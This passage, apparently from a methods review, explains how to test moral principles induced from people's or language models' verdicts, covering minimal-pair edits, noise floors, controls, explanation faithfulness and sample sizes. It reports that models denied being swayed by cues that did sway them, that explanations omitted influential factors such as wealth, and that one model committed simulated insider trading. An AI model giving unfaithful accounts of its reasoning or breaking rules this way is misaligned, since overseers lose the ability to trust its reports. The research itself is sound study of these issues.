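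Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average across the models, edits about consequences had the largest effect and edits about relationships the smallest. The effects also depended on the rule. Relationship edits added 16 points for the rule against depriving anyone of pleasure, while consequence edits added less than half a point for the rule against cheating.

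Models that rarely broke rules in the unedited stories shifted by about as much as the others. But the same shift flips more verdicts in a model that starts near 50%, so Sauter and Schirmer report the flip rate together with the share of stories in which a model starts within 10 points of 50%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such stories but still flipped often, so starting near 50% alone doesn't explain their flips.

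Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the stories to 132 people, most of them Europeans under 35. Each person read one version of each story. People responded most to relationships and least to consequences, the opposite of the models' average. They suggest that models favour explicit justifications, while people rely more on intuition, which the survey had told them to use. But the order among people is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (5 to 19 points for relationships and 4 to 13 for consequences). The models' averages also come from many more stories than the 20 that people read.

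Another finding was that a model can agree with people about the unedited stories and still respond to different edits. The survey is small for a claim about individual stories. With 132 people divided among four versions, about 33 read each one. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of a shift in one story is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 33) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points, which is as large as the biggest average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people in general do would match such noisy figures only loosely.

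### What else the edits change

Sauter and Schirmer meant to change how vividly a story presents its features while keeping the core outcomes the same, but the hostage edits change more than vividness. In the unedited story, killing the leader will already save the hostages, but preventing "further crimes" is a new benefit. The recording shows that the hostages were alive and suffering when it was made. Making the hostages your family changes the relationship, but it also adds a duty of care and may change how many hostages the reader imagines and how old they are.

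As with the lie to the hospital clerk, whether that duty is a leak depends on the exact wording of the principle under test.

The edits about consequences and emotion make the stories 10 to 12 words longer, and all the added words favour one option. A model might lean towards whichever option the story has just discussed, whatever the added words mean. To check, the researchers would need morally irrelevant edits, such as a sentence about the gang's hideout, and they acknowledge that they have none. Length is less likely to explain the effects of the relationship edits, which add only a word or two.

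A change in whether a model answers could also look like a moral shift. When a model gave no valid answer to one wording of a question, Sauter and Schirmer counted the result as 50%. If an edit led the model to answer, that figure could change even if the model's preference had not. Most models refused or gave invalid answers less than 5% of the time, so this probably matters only for a few, such as Llama 2.

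### Measuring the noise floor

A model can change its verdict on the same text because it usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose an edit has no effect, and the model calls the act wrong in 60% of its answers about either version. If a researcher asks once about each version, the two verdicts will still differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. She therefore has to compare the flip rate with the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change when she presents the identical case again.

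van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the posts in 11 ways, which fall into three families:

- Surface edits remove a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one.
- Viewpoint edits retell the post in the third person, or keep the first person but remove the forum's own vocabulary.
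- Persuasion edits add a cue about blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged every version. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict. A flip is any change from the model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post. All four models were released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

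| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint edits | Persuasion edits | Three identical runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the last column as the noise floor and conclude that surface edits mostly fall within it. However, three runs have more chances to disagree than two. If a model wavers between two verdicts and gives the rarer one with probability *q*, the chances are

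two runs disagree: 2*q*(1 − *q*)

three runs are not unanimous: 1 − *q*³ − (1 − *q*)³ = 3*q*(1 − *q*).

The first is always two-thirds of the second. The flip rates compare a new run with the most common of three verdicts, which gives slightly fewer disagreements still. The noise floor is therefore at most about 2.6% for GPT-4.1, 4.1% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen and 8.9% for DeepSeek. Surface edits flip more verdicts than that in every model except DeepSeek, so they probably have a small effect, though much smaller than that of the viewpoint edits.

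Verdicts flip most when a model's verdicts on a case are already mixed. For each of 200 posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts from each model and measured how mixed they were with *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when all five categories are equally common. At a value of 0.05, where a model almost always gives the same verdict, the predicted flip rate was between 15% and 25%. At 0.4, which corresponds to a two-to-one split between two verdicts, it was between 35% and 55%.

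A high flip rate may mean only that a set contains many borderline cases. A researcher can learn more about one pair by running each version many times and comparing how often each gets a given verdict. With 100 runs of each version and a 60% rate, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 20 points but not one of 5.

Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to remove noise can change the verdicts the researcher is trying to measure. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) varied the temperature in a published scenario that tempts a model into insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53% at 0.6. Three other models never did so at any temperature. A noise floor therefore applies only at the temperature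 where the researcher measured it.

### Changing the viewpoint and the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the viewpoint edits as preserving the content of the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 posts covering all kinds of edits and found that every one kept the central conflict. The edits can still lose or change details. One narrator writes about an old gaming chair that an ex gave "me" before the break-up. The third-person version calls the ex a "partner" and replaces "he" with "their partner", which removes his sex and makes the relationship sound current. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such rewrites can subtly alter intent or social distance, both of which can matter morally.

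They also describe the judging prompts as tailored to each story's format. If the instructions changed along with the viewpoint, some of the 24.3% may come from the instructions.

One persuasion edit was meant to help the narrator but had the opposite effect. In the original post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and ends by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the edit replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three models blamed him. Across all the posts, this kind of edit raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. The tea edit both removes a sign of doubt and adds a sign of confidence, so this pair can't show which change affected the verdicts.

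Verdicts also depend on how the researcher asks for them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured ways of asking, using 1,200 original and edited posts. One asked for the verdict first, another for the explanation first, and the third moved the same instructions into the system message, a separate text that sets up a model's task. Verdicts matched across the three methods 67.6% of the time. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the unedited posts and 11% of Claude's.

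A fourth method gave the models only the post, and another model classified their free-form replies. The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Some of this drop may come from the classification, because two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed on only 66% of them.

The paper concludes that how the question is asked matters more than any edit to the story, but the two sets of figures are hard to compare. The flip rates for edits come from the full collection, where more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, the most stable kind of verdict. The 1,200 posts contain equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so they include a larger share of less stable cases.

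A minimal pair is used to measure the difference between two versions of a case, so the way of asking matters most if it changes that difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found limited evidence that it does. The gap between structured and free replies was similar for every kind of edit, and only the explanation-first method showed a weak interaction with the edits (*p* = 0.04). A researcher who asks about both versions in the same way may therefore get a reasonable estimate of the difference even if she can't trust either verdict alone. Repeating the pair with a second way of asking would test this.

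### Rewording a case and raising the stakes

Gemini's surface edits changed a sentence at most. Libert and colleagues reworded entire cases, and the verdicts moved much more. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each of which ends with a decision:

- A monitoring agent detects a chemical leak. An engineer wants it to intervene, but its instructions require a manager's approval.
- A support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer.
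- An agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about data or send a link to the privacy policy.

Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes. The leak ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Each scenario also had three *dominance conditions*. The first left the dilemma open, and the other two added information that made one option right for everyone involved. In the chemical scenario, the manager might give permission, or the need for immediate action might disappear. The models answered each combination of wording and stakes 100 times when the dilemma was open, and 20 times in each of the other two conditions.

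*Stability* measures how little the verdicts depend on wording. At each level of stakes, Libert and colleagues calculate the variance of the five rates, one for each wording, and subtract the variance that random sampling alone would produce. Write *b* for the result, averaged over the five levels. Then

stability = 1 − √(*b* / 0.30).

The largest variance that five rates can have is 0.30, when two are 0% and three are 100%. Suppose the five wordings of a case lead a model to intervene in 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of runs. The variance is 0.025, and sampling accounts for 0.4 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.0024 of it. If the rates vary this much at every level of stakes, stability is 1 − √(0.0226 / 0.30) ≈ 0.73. A model can therefore get a score that sounds fairly good even when its rates for two wordings differ by 40 points.

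*Monotonicity* measures how consistently the verdicts move in one direction as the stakes rise. It divides the size of the change from the first rate to the last by the sum of the sizes of the changes between adjacent levels. If the rates at the five levels are 20%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 80%, the net change is 60 points and the sum is 20 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 80, so the score is 60 / 80 = 0.75. Small reversals can happen by chance, and correcting for them raises this score to about 0.83.

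Most models passed this test, with 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring at least 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the expensive plan in 96% of runs when it cost little more and in 2% when it took half of the customer's pension. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often at each level up to the fourth, then more often at the fifth.

A model whose judgments don't depend on the stakes also gets a perfect score, because its rates never reverse. The test can reveal an erratic response to a feature, but a high score doesn't show that the feature has any influence. An induced principle usually makes a stronger prediction, such as "the more the plan costs, the less acceptable it is to recommend it". To test that, a researcher also has to check the direction and size of the change, and should check what else changes with the level. For example, moving a leak towards a school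 increases the harm but also puts children at risk, which judges may treat as a separate feature.

Rewording had much larger effects than one might expect from these scores for stakes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates for different wordings at one level of stakes differed by as much as 99 points. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points at some level of stakes. Chance can't explain differences this large. If a model's true rate were 50% for every wording, the highest and lowest rates in five samples of 100 runs each would typically differ by about 12 points.

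These are each model's worst results out of 15 sets of wordings, so they aren't typical. Several models were almost perfectly consistent in the chemical scenario and very inconsistent in the financial one. Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often a model will be this sensitive, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends on the wordings being equivalent to a reader, and rewriting a whole scenario can change what a model infers in many more ways than changing one word can.

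The results show how a minimal pair tested in only one wording can mislead. Suppose a researcher's edit lowers a model's rate from 80% to 60%. If another wording of the original story would have given 30%, the 20-point effect may appear only with the wording she chose. She can test this by writing the pair in several wordings, with the two versions in each wording identical apart from the edit, and measuring how much the effect varies.

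### Cues that push in both directions

All the edits in Contextual MoralChoice favour breaking the rule. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tests cues in both directions, comparing a model's choices in every scenario without a cue, with a cue that favours option A, and with a matching cue that favours option B. The scenarios were dilemmas about whom to save, everyday dilemmas and questions from a test of social bias, and the models came from five families. Short cues moved the choices by an average of 12 to 18 points.

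In the rescue dilemmas and the bias test, models responded more strongly to cues in one direction in about 40% of the conditions where they looked neutral without a cue. Suppose a model saves patient A in 50% of runs without a cue. A user's preference for A raises this to 75%, while the same preference for B lowers it only to 45%. The model is easier to shift towards A, which the even split doesn't show. A researcher who tested only one of these preferences would find a large or a small effect depending on which one they chose.

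Some cues moved the models' choices away from the option the cues favoured, as the narrator's self-defence did in the Reddit posts. When the researchers asked about the cues, the models often recognised a cue but denied that it had affected their choice. They did this in 78% of the runs where a cue had significantly backfired. Asking a model to explain its verdict is therefore a poor substitute for editing the case and checking whether the verdict changes.

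Reasoning before the answer weakened the effect of user preferences and emotional appeals but greatly strengthened the effect of worked examples in the prompt. Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning off in their main experiment. When they turned it on for two models, the shifts changed by no more than about 1.5 points, except that the effect of consequences on Qwen3-8B fell from 17.5 points to 11.6.

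### Controls in the same sentence

An edit can change a moral verdict for reasons that aren't specifically moral. Replacing "comforting" with "mocking" in "comforting a crying child" makes the act worse, but a judge may be responding to any change from good to bad, moral or not. Including the word "morally" in the question can add to the confusion. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tried to separate moral content, general evaluation and the word "morally".

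The pairs of short phrases fall into three categories. The moral pairs differ in something like harm, honesty or loyalty. The normative pairs differ in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. One normative pair contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it. The descriptive pairs differ in how good a thing or situation is, without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 passed: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference was a moral matter, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the normative pairs 0.2.

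Liga and colleagues put each phrase into the same sentence, ending it once with "is morally" and once with "is". They had 14 models complete each version, then compared the probability of words like "right" and "good" with that of words like "wrong" and "bad". The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Liga and colleagues were studying the models' internal parts, so they changed those as well as the text. An *attention head* is a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase, and measured how much the answer changed. In tests on an earlier set of moral pairs, ten heads in each model had seemed to be specialised for moral judgment.

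That specialisation disappeared on the new pairs. With "morally" in the sentence, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect in moral and normative pairs, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the share was slightly smaller for moral pairs. The heads contributed about as much when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question, so they seem to support evaluation in general.

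The attention heads had seemed specific to moral content partly because of the controls. In the smallest Llama model, the average head had 2.25 times as large an effect on the moral pairs as on the original controls, which described things like the weather and ended in phrases such as "is typically". When Liga and colleagues instead used normative pairs that ended in "is morally" and had the same answer words as the moral pairs, the ratio fell to 1.03. The new controls differ from the original ones in ending, answer words and content, so the comparison can't show which of these lowered the ratio.

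Liga and colleagues found 91 *features* (patterns in the same model's internal activity) that responded to moral prompts but not to neutral ones. In another test, they swapped only the last words of the prompts.

| Content of the prompt | Ending | Average activity of the 91 features |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Normative, not moral | "morally" | 0.108 |
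| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Neutral | Its original neutral ending | 0.001 |

These features activated strongly on neutral prompts that ended in "morally" and barely activated on moral prompts without that ending, so most of their apparent response to moral content was a response to that one word.

When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was a matter of, the models usually identified the standard that applied, giving the annotators' standard the highest probability in 81% to 92% of cases. In eight of the models, Liga and colleagues also removed the internal signal associated with moral words or swapped it for another standard's. This weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight. So the verdict depends partly on moral content, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

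These experiments tested small models that completed short phrases, and the main results concern components inside the models. They don't measure how often a chatbot would change its verdict on a full story. The same problem with controls arises when chatbots judge full stories. Suppose a language model proposes the principle "Judges condemn cruelty", and changing "comforting" to "mocking" raises the rate of "wrong" verdicts by 40 percentage points. A researcher compares this with the effect of a neutral edit to a weather report, where she asks whether the weather is typical. A large difference between the two effects could come from cruelty, from the word "wrong" in the question, or from only one of the edits making anything worse.

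A better control keeps the sentence and the question the same but makes the act worse by a different standard. If "forgetting the tent" also raises the rate of "wrong" verdicts by 35 points over "inspecting the tent", the judge is responding mainly to good and bad conduct in general. If the increase is only 5 points, that general response explains little of the effect. The two edits should be about equally serious by their own standards, or a difference in severity could look like a difference between cruelty and carelessness. Running both pairs without the word "wrong", for example by asking what the judge would advise, would show how much the question's wording contributes to the effect.

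### Tidy pairs and noisy stories

The phrases in this experiment contain almost nothing except the feature under test. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object to using such cases to assess a model's moral ability. In real life, someone who comes across an injured person has to notice that the injury matters and the colour of the person's coat doesn't. Whoever writes a short vignette has already picked out the relevant details for the judge.

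Their first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research. Six models and a group of people without philosophical training listed the morally relevant features of each vignette, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict and said what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. Four of the six models were significantly better than the human respondents at identifying relevant features, but the advantage was small. By the published estimates, raters would prefer the best model, GPT-4o, to the human response about 58% of the time.

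The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. The new scenarios were also unpublished, whereas the models may have been trained on the older ones, so familiarity could explain part of the reversal.

If a model fails to detect a feature in a story with many distracting details, changing that feature will probably have less effect on its verdict. Suppose an edit raises the rate of "wrong" verdicts by 20 percentage points when the model detects it and has no effect otherwise. If the model detects it in 95% of short vignettes and 60% of long stories, the average effects are 19 and 12 points. Pairs of short vignettes would then overstate the feature's influence on ordinary, longer cases by more than half.

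Kilov and colleagues measured how well people thought the models had identified relevant features. They didn't measure how far the verdicts moved, so this is only a plausible inference. A model's verdict might depend on a detail it doesn't list, and some details it lists might have no effect. Extra details could also increase an effect. For instance, stealing a small sum may seem worse when we learn that the thief had plenty of money.

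Comparing studies that use different materials can't settle whether an edit's effect depends on the length of the story. The unedited stories in Contextual MoralChoice average 36 words, while the Reddit posts have at least 1,000 characters, but the two studies also use different edits, models and questions. A direct test would make the same edit to a short vignette and to a longer version of the same story, then compare how much the verdict shifts in each. The added details would have to be irrelevant to the verdict, which the researcher could check by adding them without the edit. She could also ask the model to list the facts it identified in the story, using a separate session so that the question can't influence the verdict by highlighting the edited feature.

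## Checking an induced principle against measured effects

Editing a case shows which features change a judge's verdicts. To test an induced principle, a researcher must then compare the measured effects with those the principle predicts. Researchers have made a similar comparison for the explanations that language models give of their own answers.

### Comparing explanations with effects

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 who was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few personal strengths. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. Its explanations often mentioned the applicants' traits and skills (85%) or their ages (62%), but never their gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. The model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs, and its explanations still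 never mentioned gender.

Their method extends this check to every part of a question:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the applicants' ages, and sorts them into categories.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question several times, each time replacing or removing one concept and keeping the rest.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
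4. The researchers estimate how far each concept's edits shift the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as a reason.
6. The researchers correlate the effects with these mention rates. A score of 1 means that the two rise exactly in step, and a score of 0 means that they are unrelated.

For the fourth step they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) is its probability after an edit, then

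effect = Σ *P*′(*y*) × log(*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)), summed over all answers.

Suppose a model splits evenly between two answers, and an edit raises the first to 80%. With natural logarithms, the effect is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.19. An edit that raises the second answer to 80% also has an effect of 0.19, because the measure ignores direction. Moral principles usually predict a direction, so testing one requires a signed difference, such as a 10-point fall in permission.

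Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each effect. Matton and colleagues therefore analyse all the questions in a dataset together, assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. They tested three models on 30 questions from BBQ, a test for social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The scores below have 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
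|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. All three date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may score differently.

One of the social bias questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven temperature. The model must choose who is generally incompetent, or answer "undetermined". Each entry in the next table gives a concept's effect, followed by how often the explanations cited it as a reason.

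| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when an edit removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no clearer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity. When an edit swapped the men's wealth, so that the man who asked for help was the rich one, GPT-3.5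 became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent.

The explanations left out medical evidence too. One MedQA question is about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival at the hospital had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it. It almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

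The separate effects are more informative than the overall score. On the bake sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though it hardly ever mentioned wealth, the second-largest influence on its answers. Claude scored 0.45 even though all three of its effects round to 0.03, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. Claude's score probably comes mostly from the other questions in the joint analysis, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

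Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes errors and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. A researcher using the method on moral cases would still have to check each edit for other features that could explain its effect.

### Predicting the answer to an edited case

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether a reader can use it to predict what the model will answer next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. GPT-4, for example, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

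Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation and kept those for which the explanation implied an answer. They define

precision = #{questions where the implied answer matches the model's} / #{questions with an implied answer}.

They also measure *generality*, which is higher when these questions are more varied. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it has implications for more kinds of questions.

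When people worked out the implied answers to yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision ranged from 77% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a task of choosing the better of two replies, GPT-4 worked out the implied answers, and precision ranged from 85% to 93%. Random guessing would match about half of the answers. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to justify an answer it had not chosen, so the measure can detect a bad explanation.

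People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (0.012). The ratings were noisy, but different people's ratings correlated at 0.388, so noise doesn't account for the result. An induced principle that sounds wise may therefore predict verdicts no better than one that sounds odd.

Readers can also predict some answers from general knowledge, without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests in two phases whether people predict a model's answers better after they see its explanation. Chen and colleagues measured predictions only with the explanation present. A test of an induced principle needs a baseline in which people predict without seeing the principle, since they can often guess which of two acts others will condemn.

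Even with a baseline, prediction can't separate the two principles in the trolley example unless the edited cases include some on which they disagree.

### From patterns in data to new experiments

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, started from 15 million existing Moral Machine decisions about which pedestrians a self-driving car should spare, and ended with new experiments. They fitted a simple model that gave each kind of pedestrian a value and penalized swerving and crossing illegally, then looked for decisions it predicted badly.

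The largest errors in such a big collection are often flukes. If *y* is the observed verdict, *g* the simple model's prediction and *f* the true pattern, then on average

(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + noise.

In the dilemma with the largest error, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same decisions and used its predictions as a less noisy estimate of *f*.

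The largest gaps between the two models involved humans crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. The simple model often predicted that people would spare the animals, but most people spared the humans. The researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals and repeated the comparison to find more principles. The final model predicted 76.8% of decisions, as many as the neural network.

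They then ran three preregistered experiments on effects they had found this way. In the first, people chose between saving a dog and saving a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. Participants saved the criminal 11% to 28% less often than the others, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The second tested whether people are more forgiving of children who cross illegally when no adult is with them. They found three of the four differences they had predicted, and no significant difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they expected none. The results of the third experiment, about pedestrians with no crossing signal, matched all eight predictions.

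These results are good evidence that the patterns were not flukes, but weaker evidence about why they occur. Describing a man as a criminal may make him seem dangerous or deserving of punishment, and may also make people care less whether he lives. Agrawal and colleagues favour the last explanation, and argue that the value their model gives to criminals already accounts for the others. Testing these explanations separately would require further edits to the vignettes, such as describing a criminal who has served his sentence and poses no danger.

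Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. An algorithm given only defendants' mug shots accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in those decisions. To find out which facial features the algorithm was using, the researchers altered artificial faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention, which produced pairs of similar faces. They paid other people to describe the differences, because researchers who study such pairs may see what they hope to find.

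Many of these people said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then made pairs matched on grooming, and people noticed that some faces were heavier. In real decisions, defendants rated one standard deviation better groomed were 2.0 percentage points less likely to go to jail, and those rated one standard deviation heavier were 2.8 points less likely. Controlling for demographics, other facial features and people's own guesses about who would be detained roughly halved the grooming figure but barely changed the heaviness figure.

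Next, Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly varied grooming, heaviness and criminal records, and asked online participants whom they would detain. Participants more often chose to detain people whose faces were less well groomed or less heavy. Their choices were similar to those of court judges, but they weren't judges themselves, and the altered faces may have differed in other ways. The researchers call this evidence suggestive and think only a field experiment could settle the question.

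*Inverse Constitutional AI* and similar methods look for principles behind people's choices between chatbot answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network, to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. A language model then describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates how each one relates to people's choices, controlling for the answers' length. In one dataset, answers that refused the user's request were chosen 31 percentage points less often.

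Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure any of these features affects people's preferences. They changed the labels on harmful examples in that collection, which made models trained on it much safer. This shows that the labels affect training, but it doesn't show why people chose as they did. An edit might show whether people dislike refusals as such, but a refusal also withholds what the user asked for. A fair comparison would pair the refusal with an answer that is just as unhelpful but doesn't refuse.

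None of these three studies both uses a language model to induce a moral principle from people's verdicts and then asks the same population to judge cases written to distinguish that principle from its rivals. Agrawal and colleagues come closest, but they named the features themselves.

### A procedure for the trolley example

The following procedure combines methods from many studies. It tests the principle "Do not use people as means" on the invented trolley rescues.

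1. State the feature, the direction and the scope. The feature is that the rescue works only because of the victim's body or presence. The principle predicts that this lowers permission in cases where an agent kills one person to save several. Decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, such as 10 points.
2. List the rivals. Contact accompanied means in all the original cases, and personal force or a lower chance of success may have done so too. A second language model can suggest more candidates by inducing its own principle from the same verdicts.
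3. Write pairs for the target and each rival in several backgrounds. Means and contact require four versions of each story. Several people should write them, including some stories without trolleys.
4. Check the edits with readers who give no verdicts. Ask whether the agent needed the victim's body, whether he touched the victim, how angry he seemed and how likely the rescue was to work. Each edit should change only the answer about its own feature.
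5. Add placebo edits of similar length, such as a change to the colour of the victim's coat.
6. Collect verdicts from the original judges or a new sample from the same population, using the original question and assigning versions at random. Repeat some identical cases to measure the noise floor.
7. Estimate each feature's effect in every background, then the interactions.
8. Compare the results with predictions written down beforehand for the principle and its rivals.

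Retesting the original judges is the best way to find out what drove their verdicts, but they may remember the first set of cases. A new sample of judges avoids this problem, but supports a conclusion about the population rather than about the original judges.

In the last step, the researcher turns each principle into numerical predictions. In the original verdicts, the permission rate is 85% when neither feature is present and 30% when both are. The four accounts below fit these rates equally well but predict different results for the new cases.

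| Account | Means without contact | Contact without means | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only means matters | 30% | 85% | 35 points |
| Only contact matters | 85% | 30% | 20 points |
| Only the combination matters | 85% | 85% | 17.5 points |
| Both matter equally, and their effects add up | 57.5% | 57.5% | 10 points |
| Actual verdicts | 75% | 60% | |

The language model's principle, in the first row, predicts worst. The account in the fourth row predicts best, but it is still wrong because contact has a larger effect than means and the two interact. A principle can therefore predict better than the listed alternatives and still not describe the verdicts well.

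### Why a language model cannot replace the judges

Using a language model instead of people to judge the new cases might save money. But Sauter and Schirmer found that a model's verdicts can match people's on a set of stories and then change differently when someone edits the stories. A model that reproduces the original 85% and 30% could therefore give verdicts that depend on means and contact quite differently from those of the people originally surveyed.

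The model's training data may also include published trolley experiments, and its verdicts may repeat their results. If the same model proposed the principle, its verdicts may reflect the assumptions about morality that shaped the principle. Their agreement with the principle would then be poor evidence about people's moral judgments.

Running one model many times also doesn't show how people vary. If a model permits an act in 60 of 100 runs, the split comes from randomness in how its words are selected, whereas the same split among 100 people may arise because some hold different principles from others. More runs only make the estimate of that model's behaviour more precise.

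Researchers can still use models to draft stories and find confusing wording before people see them. If a model gave the original verdicts, the researcher should have that model judge the stories, using the same version and settings.

### How many judges the test needs

*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. Suppose the researcher wants 80% power, uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, and shows each version to a separate group. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who permit the act in the two versions, each version needs about

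*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

judges. Without contact, using someone as a means lowers permission from 85% to 75%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.10² ≈ 247, or about 250 judges per version.

With contact, it lowers permission from 60% to 30%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.30² ≈ 39, or about 40 judges per version.

A researcher who planned for the larger effect and recruited 40 judges per version would probably miss the smaller one, and might conclude that whether the harm is a means matters only when there is contact.

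The 20-point interaction depends on all four versions, so their variances add, and detecting it requires 7.84 × 0.765 / 0.20² ≈ 150 judges per version. With 250 judges per version, 1,000 in total, the study has enough power to detect the interaction and both effects.

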